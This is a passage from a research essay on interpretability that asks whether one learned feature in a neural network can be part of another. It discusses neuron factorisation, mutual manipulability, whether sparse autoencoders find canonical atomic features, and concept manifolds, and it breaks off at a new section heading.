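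In the layer after the car neuron, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition. The car and dog features therefore share neurons, but neither concept is part of the other.

### Factorising neuron activations

In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) looked for groups of neurons that work together in language models' MLP layers, which process each token separately. Each neuron j has an activation aⱼ and a fixed output vector vⱼ, and the layer's output is a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …. Neurons that activate together therefore add a characteristic combination of vectors to the output.

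Their method, semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation, works as follows:

1. Run the model on a set of texts and record the activations in a table A, with one row per neuron and one column per token.
2. Choose a number of features, k, and find two smaller tables such that A ≈ ZY. Each column of Z is a feature, which gives every neuron a weight. Each column of Y gives the amount of every feature in one token's activations.
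3. Allow negative numbers in Z but not in Y. The method then builds each token's activations by adding features, never by subtracting them.
4. Improve Z and Y in turn. In each feature, keep only the largest weights, usually the top 1 per cent, and set the rest to zero.

Y records which tokens use each feature, so researchers can name the feature from those tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, more than three quarters of the features responded more strongly to new sentences about the named concept than to neutral ones. Amplifying these features also steered the models' writing towards the concept better than amplifying SAE features did. These factorisations had a few hundred features, far fewer than most SAE dictionaries.

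Shafran and colleagues then applied the method to the features themselves, with a smaller k each time. Suppose the Monday feature has weights (2, 1, 0) on three neurons and the Tuesday feature has weights (2, 0, 1) on the same neurons. If the next factorisation allows only one feature, the best choice is (2, 0.5, 0.5), which approximates both day features equally well. Its largest weight is on the neuron that the two days share.

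Using 200 sentences about units of time, this procedure merged GPT-2 Small's features for particular days into broader ones, such as "weekend" and "day of week". Shafran and colleagues describe the result as the inverse of feature splitting. Mathematically, each specific feature is approximately a sum of general ones, so the general concept is part of the specific one. This was also true for vector components, but not for inclusion of cases.

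### What the days of the week share

Shafran and colleagues also listed the most heavily weighted neurons in the feature for each day of the week and counted how many each pair of features shared. The seven day features shared many neurons with one another and few with randomly chosen features. The Saturday and Sunday features shared more neurons with each other than with the features for the other five days.

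To find out what these neurons do, the researchers gave GPT-2 Large the prompt "I think that" and amplified either the neurons common to all seven days or those exclusive to a single day. The table gives the change in the logits of the days' names. Logits are the scores that a model converts into probabilities.

| Neurons amplified | Change for that day | Change for the other days |
|---|---|---|
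| Monday only | +2.0 | −1.2 to −0.1 |
| Tuesday only | +0.5 | −3.3 to −2.2 |
| Wednesday only | +2.5 | −4.3 to −2.7 |
| Thursday only | +4.5 | −1.7 to +0.6 |
| Friday only | +1.3 | −2.9 to −1.6 |
| Saturday only | +2.4 | −0.7 to +0.7 |
| Sunday only | +2.6 | −2.0 to −0.4 |
| Shared by all seven | +4.7 to +6.0 for every day | – |

The shared neurons promoted all the days of the week. Each day's exclusive neurons promoted that day and lowered the others, except that Thursday's raised Wednesday slightly and Saturday's raised Sunday. This resembles the geometry that Park and colleagues described, in which the animal vector promotes all animals and a refinement favours mammals over other animals.

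The shared neurons lie inside each day's set by definition, because the researchers selected the neurons that all seven sets had in common. They discovered that such neurons exist and promote all seven days. A stronger test would start with the "day of week" feature from the repeated factorisation and check whether its neurons are the shared ones.

It's also unclear how specific the effect is, because Shafran and colleagues report changes only for the names of days. The shared neurons might promote months as well. If they raised every word's logit by the same amount, the probabilities wouldn't change. Amplifying the neurons shows what they can do, but testing whether the model needs them would require silencing them.

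If the shared neurons count as the machinery for "day of the week", that concept is part of "Monday". Weak supplementation holds because Monday's set has other neurons too. Sets of neurons also obey extensionality, but features don't, because a feature includes weights. For example, the weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) on the same two neurons give different features.

Features can also share neurons for reasons unrelated to parthood. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) describes a network that checks whether two inputs, x₃ and x₆, are both true. Both inputs connect to neurons 4 and 10 with weight 1, and each neuron computes ReLU(x₃ + x₆ − 1), which is 1 if both inputs are true and 0 otherwise. The inputs use exactly the same neurons because the network has to combine them, but neither input is part of the other.

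Adler and colleagues treat overlap between the neurons used by different computations as interference. Their evidence comes from small networks trained mostly on logical formulas, so it bears only indirectly on language models. Interference probably doesn't explain why the days of the week share many more neurons than random features do. The days may share neurons partly because the model uses them in the same later computations.

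### A test built from part relations

Shafran and colleagues ran a broader test with 50 nouns. They looked up each noun's parts, materials and members in ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts, and had a language model write sentences about these relations, such as a tire being part of a car. They factorised the activations for the 873 sentences into 500 features, and then factorised those into 200 broader ones. The second factorisation also determined which of the 500 features were children of each broader one.

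The researchers then intervened on one feature at a time, using 20 prompts, and listed the tokens whose logits rose most. They defined coverage as the share of tokens in the children's top-ten lists that also appeared in the parent's top 50. If a parent has two children whose lists don't overlap, a coverage of 0.45 means that 9 of the children's 20 tokens are in the parent's top 50.

| Model | Parents tested | Average coverage | Coverage with random children |
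|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93 | 0.46 | 0.05 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 67 | 0.37 | 0.00 |

Parents and children clearly have related effects, but the links between them came from the factorisation, and ConceptNet only supplied the topics of the sentences. A link could be a kind-of relation, with the parent standing for vehicles and the child for cars, or an association, with the parent standing for driving and the child for tires. One of Shafran and colleagues' published hierarchies even groups features with similar syntax but different meanings.

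The random baseline doesn't help separate these relations, because any two features on the same topic would probably beat it. A test of part-of would need to compare feature pairs labelled as part-of, such as wheel and car, with kind-of pairs and with pairs that merely occur together, such as car and road.

Children with the same parent also have surprisingly different effects, and their top-ten lists overlapped by only about 1 per cent. Shafran and colleagues take this as a sign that the children specialise. But if the children shared the parent's neurons as the days of the week do, we would expect them to promote some of the same tokens. The shared effect may be too weak to reach the top ten, or these parents may not be components of their children in the way "day of the week" seems to be a component of "Monday".

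### Causes are not parts

A wheel detector that feeds a car detector may simply provide evidence of a car. A road detector could do the same, because cars are often on roads, but a road is not part of a car.

A more general objection draws on David Lewis's view that a cause can't overlap its effect. Saying a whole sentence, for example, doesn't cause one to say its first half. If the wheel detector's activity causes the car neuron's activity, then by this principle neither activity is part of the other, and the causal connection between them would be evidence against parthood.

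One reply is that both activities are parts of a larger process, recognising a car, which starts with the image and ends with the response of the car neuron. Detecting wheels is one step in this process. On this view, "wheel is part of car" means that detecting wheels is part of recognising cars. Craver and Bechtel similarly analyse apparent causation between levels as causation within a level combined with constitution between levels.

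We still need a way to tell which activities in a network are steps in that process. Biologists face the same problem, and Williams and colleagues argue that interpretability researchers are looking for the same type of explanation, an account of how organised components produce a phenomenon.

### Mutual manipulability and its critics

The philosopher Carl Craver proposed a test for such components in his 2007 book *Explaining the Brain*. He called it mutual manipulability. A component's activity is relevant to what a system does if three conditions hold:

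- The component is part of the system.
- Some change to the component's activity changes what the system does.
- Some change to what the system does changes the component's activity.

For example, a roundworm backs away when something touches its head. If inhibiting a neuron stops the worm from reversing, and touching the worm's head makes the neuron fire, the neuron passes the test. Craver also used the test to exclude activities that merely accompany a process. Blood flow in the brain increases during mental tasks, but preventing the increase doesn't stop people from performing them, so he concluded that the increase isn't a component of the mechanism.

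Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, argue that the third condition can't be met. Craver required ideal interventions, which must change the whole and affect the part only through it. But a whole can't change unless some of its parts do, so anything that changes the whole also changes a part directly. Kistler (2025), in *Constitution and Causation in Mechanisms*, also holds that the requirements on interventions rule out mutual manipulability.

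In response, Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, reinterpret the experiments. Touching the worm's head doesn't act on the whole behaviour. It starts a process, and the neuron's firing is a later stage of that process. Their revised test has four conditions, which are jointly sufficient:

- Silencing: when experimenters start the process but inhibit the component, the outcome changes or doesn't occur.
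- Stimulation: when they activate the component directly, the outcome occurs.
- Recording: when they start the process normally and the outcome occurs, the component is active.
- Matching: the activity that they silence or stimulate is of the same kind, and in the same range of strengths, as the activity they record.

A component that passes the test lies causally between the start and the outcome of the process. Craver and colleagues hold that being a constituent of the process consists in lying between them in this way.

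The revised test avoids the impossible interventions, but Baumgartner and Casini object that it turns constitution into a kind of causation. Şerban (2026) agrees in *Rethinking interlevel experiments*, arguing that the revision replaces hierarchies of parts and wholes with sequences of causes in time. The revised test also drops the condition that the component be part of the system. Craver and colleagues consider that condition empty if "the system" just means everything involved in the process.

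The revised test can also miss real components. Removing one kidney may have no measurable effect because the other compensates. A bicycle's bottom bracket, which holds the spindle between the pedals, doesn't change during pedalling, so one can't stimulate it or record a response. Similar problems could arise in networks, since a second group of neurons may take over from a silenced one, and a layer's constant terms stay the same for every input.

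### What the test would require in a network

To test whether detecting wheels is part of recognising cars, a researcher would silence the wheel detector on pictures of cars and check whether the car neuron responds less. They would also activate the wheel detector on other pictures and check whether the car neuron responds more, keeping the artificial activation within the detector's normal range. Finally, they would confirm that the wheel detector is normally active on pictures of cars.

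The weekday experiment tests only stimulation. A full version would use texts whose next word should be the name of a day, such as "The day after Sunday is". The researcher would record whether the shared neurons are active, silence them to see whether "Monday" becomes less probable, and amplify them only to levels they reach on ordinary texts.

All these experiments should use the same prompts. Baumgartner and Casini construct a case in which a component meets every condition of the revised test, although the input never affects the outcome through it. The input affects the component in one context, and the component affects the outcome only in others. In a language model, the shared neurons might respond to days in diary entries but affect the output only in news reports. Similarly, Joshi and colleagues hold that an intervention supports only claims about how an edit changes some measure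 over a set of prompts.

Even a perfect result would not distinguish parts of a car, such as wheels, from other evidence of a car, such as roads. If the network uses roads as evidence of cars, its road detector could meet all four conditions. Detecting roads may well then be part of how the network recognises cars, but roads are still not parts of cars. The left-facing dog head detector would also meet the conditions, as a step in recognising dog heads, although a left-facing dog head is a kind of dog head, not a part of one.

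Baumgartner and Casini's own account distinguishes more sharply between causes and constituents. It starts with a set of the phenomenon's spatio-temporal parts. These parts are its constituents if the set contains nothing superfluous and nothing can change the phenomenon without also changing at least one of them. Every attempt to find a cause that changes the phenomenon but none of these parts must fail.

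This separates the two examples. A researcher can set the car neuron's activation directly and leave the wheel detector alone, so the wheel detector is a cause of the car neuron's activity, not a constituent of it. But if the Monday feature is a weighted sum of neurons, changing its value requires changing at least one of those neurons, so the neurons it shares with the other days are among its constituents. Whether "day of the week" is part of "Monday" then depends on whether the shared neurons represent days of the week. The amplification experiment is evidence that they do, but doesn't establish it.

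## Whether the network has basic concepts or only ways of dividing it

Most claims that one feature is part of another depend on an SAE's dictionary, and a feature may have parts in one dictionary but none in another that fits the activations equally well. Some researchers think the network builds its activations from a fixed stock of basic features, so only one dictionary is right. These features would be mereological atoms, with no parts of their own. Lewis Smith questioned this idea in *The "strong" feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), and later experiments provided much better evidence against it.

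### What a small dictionary leaves out

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether SAEs find a canonical list of features, one that is unique, complete and atomic (none of its features divides into smaller ones). They used eight SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features, and two trained on Gemma 2 2B.

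Leask and colleagues' first method, stitching, adds a feature from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the feature carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller dictionary already had that information, which is now counted twice, so the new feature should replace the old ones that carried it. Testing every combination would take too long, so they used cosine similarity to sort the features into these two groups. In GPT-2, a feature counted as new if its similarity to every feature in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7.

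By this measure, 657 of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary were new. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smallest dictionary had a similarity to it of only about 0.3. On texts that activated this feature, the smallest dictionary's reconstruction error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger dictionary's rose from 2.23 to 2.52.

So small dictionaries are incomplete, but that is no objection to basic features. A short list of chemical elements is incomplete too.

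Feature splitting is a bigger problem. In an earlier experiment by Bricken and colleagues, a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, split into three features in a larger dictionary: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded text. Leask and colleagues also found the reverse, where a feature in a larger dictionary resembled several features in a smaller one. They illustrate this with objects in three colours and three shapes. A dictionary can represent each object with two of six features, such as "blue" and "square", or with one of nine, such as "blue square". SAEs are trained to use few features at a time, so a large dictionary may learn the nine. "Blue square" would then be a single feature with no parts, although the six-feature dictionary builds it from "blue" and "square".

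Splitting can also improve an SAE's score when the network has nothing further to divide. Suppose an input has 3 units of one feature and 4 of another, at right angles. Using both features gives a total activation of 7. A single feature along (0.6, 0.8) reconstructs the same vector with an activation of 5, so if an SAE penalises total activation, adding a direction for each common mixture improves its score. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a case in which a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 features has a lower sum of error and sparsity penalty than the best dictionary of two features.

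### Einstein's components

In their second method, Leask and colleagues look for parts directly, using a meta-SAE. This is an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE instead of on a network's activations. They trained one on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE. It has 2,304 meta-features, about four of which are active for each direction.

| Feature | Meta-features that compose it |
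|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity, words starting with a capital E |
| Rugby | sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland, words starting with R |
| Android operating system | mobile phones, operating systems, Californian cities |

Parthood here is a relation between vectors, so the vector for "scientist" is part of the vector for "Einstein". The meta-features also closely resembled the features of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 features. When Leask and colleagues replaced the meta-features with the nearest directions from ordinary SAEs and retrained the encoder, reconstruction worsened only slightly. They conclude that features of large dictionaries are often compositions of features from small ones.

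The meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions. The rest of the Einstein direction could be a feature specific to Einstein, as someone who believes in basic features would expect. Given descriptions of a feature's components, a language model picked the right feature from five options 73 per cent of the time, but a list of topics associated with Einstein would probably let it do as well. Leask and colleagues also chose the number of meta-features, so a larger meta-SAE might divide Einstein differently. They are uncertain whether canonical units exist and recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task.

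### Different seeds, different features

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights. Both had 32,768 features and were trained on the same layer of Pythia 160M, using the same text in the same order. Paulo and Belrose then paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other to make the pairs as similar as possible overall. A pair counted as a match if its two encoder vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and its two decoder vectors did too.

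Only 42 per cent of the features had a match. The figure was 30 per cent with 131,000 features and the larger model Llama 3 8B. Even with nine seeds, about 35 per cent of the features in a Pythia dictionary had no match in any of the other eight dictionaries. Some of the unmatched features had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but the feature paired with it in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10.

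The overlap fell as dictionaries grew, whereas we would expect it to rise if larger SAEs were converging on one true list. The overlap rose with longer training and was higher for SAEs that penalise total activation than for TopK SAEs, which keep only the k most active features on each input. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE's features are a useful decomposition of the activations, not the list of features the model really uses.

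A larger experiment makes the disagreement look less serious. For *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs, and most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. They chose that ratio because unstable features are active less often. Unstable features also tended to respond to surface details. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of their automatically generated descriptions, compared with 11 per cent for stable features.

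The unstable features in different runs had different directions but lay in roughly the same subspace. For example, if that subspace were a plane, the features might lie along its horizontal and vertical axes in one run and along its two diagonals in another. This dependence on the random seed undermines the claim that one direction is part of another, but one subspace could still lie inside another in every run.

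### The case for atoms

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that dictionaries would differ in these ways even if a network had basic features. The same three researchers proved the bounds on how many features a network can store. Their new theory starts from one postulate, which has two conditions:

- There is a list of M directions such that every activation vector is a sum of at most K of them, with no negative weights.
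- The directions are far enough apart for the weights to be recoverable. If A is the matrix of directions, then ‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for some fixed γ above zero and every v with at most 2K non-zero entries.

The second condition ensures that different combinations of K features never produce the same vector. It uses 2K because two such combinations can differ in up to 2K places.

Their first theorem is that this list is unique among efficient dictionaries. Any dictionary that reproduces every activation exactly must sometimes use at least K features at once, and any other exact dictionary with fewer than M features must sometimes use at least 2K. For example, if a network has a million atoms and never uses more than 30 at a time, an exact dictionary with 999,999 features would need at least 60 for some inputs.

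The theorem assumes that every combination of K atoms occurs in the inputs, and that the atoms' strengths vary too freely to fit into a finite number of lower-dimensional slices. The coloured shapes fail the first condition because no object is both red and blue. They also fail the second if every colour and shape always has strength 1, and the dictionary of nine composites then reproduces every object exactly with one active feature instead of two. If the strengths vary separately, a single "blue square" direction can't reproduce both an input that is strongly blue but barely square and one that is equally blue and square. The sceptics' example is therefore consistent with the theorem, and which one applies to a real network depends on whether its inputs are more like the coloured shapes or the varied inputs the theorem assumes.

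Hierarchies of kinds also fail the condition, because every input about a spaniel is also about a dog. The uniqueness theorem therefore doesn't apply to nested features, for which parthood matters most.

The theorem also doesn't show that the postulate is true, because its proof assumes that a suitable list exists. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) defines atoms differently, with a corrected measure of the angle between vectors, and proves its own uniqueness result under its own conditions. That proof also assumes that a suitable list exists.

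### What a dictionary that is too small should find

A real SAE has room for only some of the atoms and reproduces the activations only approximately. Peng and colleagues prove a second theorem for this case, the recovery principle. Let pᵢ be the probability that atom i is active on an input, and let T(m) be the sum of these probabilities for all atoms except the m most common. A good enough dictionary of size m recovers every atom for which

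pᵢ ≥ C × T(m),

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on the size of the dictionary or the number of atoms. As m grows, T(m) shrinks, so larger dictionaries recover more atoms and keep the common ones.

This theorem requires that, for any two atoms, each occurs reasonably often without the other. If "tree" and "pavement" always occurred together, nothing in the activations would distinguish them. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) uses a different argument to reach a related conclusion, that training keeps features stable when switching one off still lets the others take their usual range of values. A parent feature and its child don't meet this condition, because switching off the parent also switches off the child.

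The guarantee is weak. If the probability of the i-th most common atom falls in proportion to 1/i², a dictionary 100 times larger is guaranteed to recover only about ten times as many atoms. Peng and colleagues recovered far more than that in simulations with known atoms. But the theorem also assumes that training gets close to the best possible dictionary, and training can fall short of that. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* reports simulations in which none of 200 trained SAEs recovered all 256 true features, and they matched 0.42 per cent of the features on average. An SAE can therefore fail to find basic features even when they exist, which weakens the sceptics' argument from random seeds.

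### Three predictions

Peng and colleagues derive three predictions: many features of a small dictionary should persist in every larger one, dictionaries trained on different texts should share features, and large enough dictionaries should contain both parents and children. They test these predictions on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, using about 90 million texts and dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features.

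In the test of the first prediction, a feature counted as persistent if it had a match in every larger dictionary, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. At a dictionary size of 4,096, 73 per cent of the Gemini features and 69 per cent of the Nemotron features persisted. Comparing the features' activations instead of their directions gave 60 and 66 per cent. More common features were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts.

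They also trained some of the Gemini dictionaries again with another seed.

| Dictionary size | Features with a match in every larger dictionary | Features with a match in a second run of the same size |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59% | 92% |
| 4,096 | 73% | 87% |
| 32,768 | 48% | 54% |

This is good evidence of a common core of features, since directions in a space of 3,072 dimensions would almost never match this closely by chance. But the last column confirms Paulo and Belrose's finding that larger dictionaries agree less between seeds. If the atomic theory is right, the disagreement should be over rare features that the dictionary is still too small to recover, and it should shrink once dictionaries are large enough. However, Peng and colleagues didn't repeat their largest dictionary with a second seed.

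To test the second prediction, they trained dictionaries of 16,384 features on five collections of text, including one with Wikipedia material and one without. Between 26 and 59 per cent of the features matched across any two collections. For principal components, the median match was 1 per cent and the highest was 15 per cent. Some of the collections overlapped, so the higher percentages come partly from shared text.

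To test the third prediction, they used three hierarchies based on the first letters of words, the countries and continents of cities, and the taxonomy of species. For each category, they found the single feature that best identified its members, then tested it on held-out examples. At every level of all three hierarchies, the average score was highest with dictionaries of 65,536 or 131,072 features. Larger dictionaries offer more features to choose from, so some improvement was likely anyway, but broad categories improved along with narrow ones.

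The geographical test is weaker evidence than the other two. The researchers tested for countries by embedding the question "what country is Lyon in" and for continents by embedding a separate question, because without such questions no dictionary reliably identified the continent. The test therefore doesn't show that the feature for Europe is active whenever the feature for France is.

Peng and colleagues also searched the largest Gemini dictionary and found 114,762 pairs in which one feature was usually active when a narrower one was. One chain led from food to potatoes to hash browns, and another from music to jazz to John Coltrane. Coltrane was a jazz musician, not a kind of jazz, so these pairs again mix several relations.

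An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, mainly for search and comparison. Leask and colleagues, Paulo and Belrose, and Gerasimov and colleagues studied layers inside models that predict the next word. The positive and negative results therefore come from different kinds of network, and Peng and colleagues describe testing such inner layers as a natural next step.

### One, two or three features for pets

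Peng and colleagues explain feature splitting with three atoms, pet, cat and dog, which are vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another. A text about a cat has the vector pet + cat, and a text about a dog has pet + dog. What an SAE learns depends on how many features are available to represent these atoms.

| Features available | Learned directions, before scaling to length 1 | Reconstruction of a cat text | Is any feature active for both animals? |
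|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 pet + cat + dog | pet + ½ cat + ½ dog | yes |
| 2 | pet + cat; pet + dog | pet + cat | no |
| 3 | pet; cat; dog | pet + cat | yes |

With one feature, the SAE can't distinguish cats from dogs, and the squared error for each text is 0.5. With two, the reconstruction is perfect, but there is no general pet feature. With three, the pet feature is back. Peng and colleagues call the mixed directions in the first two rows molecules. Which atoms the SAE treats as a unit is a version of the special composition question, and the answer depends on the size of the dictionary.

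The example doesn't yet show why an SAE would learn the features in the third row, since the two molecules already reconstruct both texts perfectly with one active feature per text instead of two. The third feature is useful if the strengths vary separately. For example, the dog molecule's best reconstruction of pet + ½ dog is ¾ pet + ¾ dog, which has a squared error of 0.125. Peng and colleagues' theorem for hierarchies assumes that strengths vary in this way. If "pet" never varied independently of "cat" and "dog" in real texts, the molecules would be the better description and there would be little reason to call "pet" an atom.

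### Words beginning with "a"

The same pattern appears in the Gemini dictionaries. Peng and colleagues embedded single words and looked for features that identified words beginning with "a", "ah", "ab", "ap" and "as". They treated the features of the largest dictionary as atoms and wrote the features of smaller dictionaries as sums of them. The last four columns show the percentage of words with each beginning that activated the feature.

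| Dictionary size | Main components of the feature | ah | ab | ap | as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.91 a, with a little of each child | 100 | 96 | 88 | 99 |
| 2,048 | 0.92 a + 0.10 ah | 100 | 24 | 34 | 39 |
| 2,048 | 0.85 ab + 0.36 a | 0 | 87 | 0 | 0 |
| 2,048 | 0.84 ap + 0.34 a | 0 | 0 | 89 | 0 |
| 2,048 | 0.79 as + 0.36 a | 3 | 0 | 0 | 78 |
| 131,072 | a | 100 | 95 | 93 | 98 |

In the dictionary of 2,048 features, the "a" feature misses most words beginning with "ab", "ap" and "as", and the features for those beginnings contain some of the "a" direction. In the largest dictionary, the "a" feature covers nearly all the words again, and each of the four longer beginnings also has a separate feature. This is hard to reconcile with the view that larger dictionaries only divide features more finely.

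Whether the parent disappears also depends on how many features the SAE may use at once. The SAE with 2,048 features could use 32 at once, and the largest could use 128. When the researchers allowed 128 in smaller dictionaries too, the "a" feature no longer got worse before it got better. Allowing too few active features may therefore cause splitting even when the dictionary has room for the parent.

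This suggests an explanation of the Einstein result. As Leask and colleagues increased their GPT-2 dictionaries from 768 to 98,304 features, the average number of active features stayed between 35 and 44. On Peng and colleagues' account, that would make a large dictionary more likely to learn molecules. But allowing more active features wouldn't simply solve the problem, because Paulo and Belrose found that it reduced the agreement between seeds.

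Leask and colleagues split features from a large dictionary into parts that resemble features from a small one. Peng and colleagues went the other way, writing a feature for "transform" from their 4,096-feature dictionary as a sum of 17 features from their 131,072-feature dictionary, including ones for the Transformers franchise, electrical transformers and change in general. Sums of vectors can often be reversed like this. If u = a + b and v = a − b, then a = ½u + ½v. Writing one feature as a sum of others is therefore not enough to show which of them is basic.

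### How much of the parent is in the child

Even if the atomic theory is right, it doesn't determine whether a parent's direction is part of its child's. Let aₚ and a꜀ be the directions of a parent and child, and zₚ and z꜀ their activations. If the child is active only when the parent is, then for any λ of zero or more,

zₚaₚ + z꜀a꜀ = (zₚ + λz꜀)aₚ + z꜀(a꜀ − λaₚ).

The right-hand side subtracts λ times the parent's direction from the child's direction and raises the parent's activation to compensate, so the total is the same. Each feature is also active on the same inputs as before, because the parent was already active whenever the child was.

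Suppose the animal direction is (1, 0) and a text about a dog has the vector (2, 1).

| λ | Dog direction | Animal activation | Dog activation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | (2, 1) |
| 1 | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | (2, 1) |
| 2 | (−1, 1) | 3 | 1 | (2, 1) |

In the first row, the dog direction contains the animal direction. In the second, the two are perpendicular, and in the third, the dog direction points partly away from the animal direction. An SAE would rescale the directions to length 1, which changes the dog activation but not the angles. So if a part is a component of a vector, "animal" is part of "dog" only in the first row. But "dog" is part of "animal" in all three rows if being a part means that every case of one concept is also a case of the other.

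Peng and colleagues therefore claim less for hierarchical features than for others. They prove that a large enough dictionary identifies when each parent and child feature is active, but they don't prove that it recovers the features' directions.

λ can't be negative if a child can be stronger than its parent. For a text with 0.2 units of animal and 1 of dog, moving a further unit of animal into the dog direction would require an animal activation of −0.8, which the postulate forbids. If the child is never stronger, some of the parent can move into the child's direction, and in the extreme case this leads to feature absorption.

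We could select one row by adding an assumption. For example, if we require the strengths of animal and dog to vary independently among texts about dogs, at most one value of λ meets this requirement, because any increase in λ makes the animal activation rise with the dog activation. We could instead require the directions to be perpendicular, as in Park and colleagues' geometry. The two requirements may lead to different rows, and we can't tell from the activations alone which to adopt.

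### Concepts that form curves

Peng and colleagues' postulate gives each basic feature a single direction, but some concepts vary continuously. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied concepts such as dates, temperatures and colours in a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Each concept formed a manifold, a smooth curve or surface in activation space. For example, the days of the week lay in order around a loop.

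Moving the activations gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday changed the model's output probabilities smoothly, so the model responds sensibly to the points in between. This is only weak evidence that the curve is the real unit, because the model would probably respond the same way if one separate feature faded out while another faded in.

An SAE can represent a curve with a few features that are all active along its whole length, or it can tile the curve, with each feature covering one stretch. Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs of five designs and found a messy version of tiling, in which many overlapping features shared each curve. Among the features for calendar years, some responded to the last digit and became active every ten years, while others marked the decade.

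Tiling could explain why dictionaries differ between seeds. Suppose a concept forms a circle in a plane. Four features pointing north, east, south and west can reproduce every point on the circle with at most two active at once, and so can four pointing north-east, south-east, south-west and north-west. If the points are spread evenly around the circle, neither set is better. On this view, "Wednesday" may be a stretch of the circle that one run happens to cover with a single feature.

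Neither set of four can be atoms under the atomic theory, because its second condition requires any 2K directions to be linearly independent, and at most two directions in a plane are. For the theory to hold, the features for days or months must span more than two dimensions, and the curve must appear because their activations vary together. Peng and colleagues give two examples of such curves, using only the features' activations and ignoring their directions. The activations of twelve month-related features arranged 366 dates in a curved pattern, and those of eight colour features did the same for 374 colours. The researchers chose these features by inspection, and every date included the name of its month, so it isn't surprising that features for months were useful. The examples show that a list of features can produce a curve, but not that the features are more basic than the curve.

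*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), a study of how a language model determines where to break a line, treats features and curves as sometimes equivalent descriptions of the same mechanism. It found the curves simpler, because a dictionary of features breaks the mechanism into many small pieces.

If a concept is a curve, it resembles gunk, and larger and larger dictionaries could keep dividing it without reaching a basic feature. A network might also have atoms for some concepts and none for others. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) describes a weaker form of the linear representation hypothesis along these lines, in which activations are sums of nearly perpendicular manifolds, only some of which are single directions.

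Treating concepts as regions instead of directions doesn't guarantee a unique way to divide an activation either. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes the hypothesis that each concept occupies a region and that activations are sums of points from several regions. If two concepts can each contribute anything from 0 to 2 along the same line, a total of 3 could be 1 + 2 or 2 + 1.

### What would settle the dispute

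It would be useful to train much larger SAE dictionaries, with several seeds, on the inner layers of a language model. If the network has basic concepts, common features should stop dividing at some dictionary size, and different seeds should increasingly agree on them. Dates would be a good test case. If months are basic, the boundaries between features should fall at the end of a month in every run; if the SAE is dividing a smooth curve into pieces, the boundaries should shift from one seed to the next. The texts would have to give dates without naming the month, for instance as the number of days since New Year, because otherwise the wording alone could fix the boundaries.

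The atomic theory also needs an independent way to estimate K, the largest number of atoms active at once. At present, when a parent feature disappears, defenders of the theory can always say that the SAE allowed too few active features. Estimating K before training would let researchers check that explanation and make the theory much easier to refute.

Another control would be to repeat the persistence test on a network with random weights. Gerasimov and colleagues cite work by Heap and colleagues in which SAEs trained on such networks still produced features with plausible meanings. If features persisted just as well in a random network, their stability would come from patterns in the text and would be little evidence of what the trained network had learned.

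Even a perfectly stable list might not match the concepts the network uses. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post written at Apollo Research, distinguishes features of the activations, which explain their statistical structure, from features of the model, which its own computations use. In the discussion below the post, a defender of the argument says that activations may have a compositional structure that the model doesn't use, but accepts that this point is not conclusive.

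To find features of the model, researchers have to look at how its weights write and read the activations. In the example of the dog text, they could look for the components that respond specifically to dogs and see what they add to the activation vector. If these components add (1, 1), the network itself writes some of the animal direction as part of "dog". If they add (0, 1) while other components write the animal direction for every animal, the network writes the two separately. Researchers can also look at how later layers read the activations. If these layers respond to the animal direction in the same way for dogs, cats and horses, "animal" is plausibly a unit that the network uses, even if some dictionaries have no feature for it.

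## Whether part claims carry over from image models to language models

In a photograph of a car, the wheel's region lies inside the car's. GLOM and the slot models used this fact to record which part belongs to which whole. A language model seems to have nothing similar. Its activation vector for the word "car" is a list of numbers, and the wheels aren't at any particular place in the list. If image models represent parts only because images have a layout, findings about how they do it won't carry over to language models.

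This argument depends on the assumptions that layout is enough for an image model to learn which concepts are parts of others, and that text has no layout of its own. Experiments on image models cast doubt on the first assumption, and sentence structure casts doubt on the second.

### What a grid of patches provides

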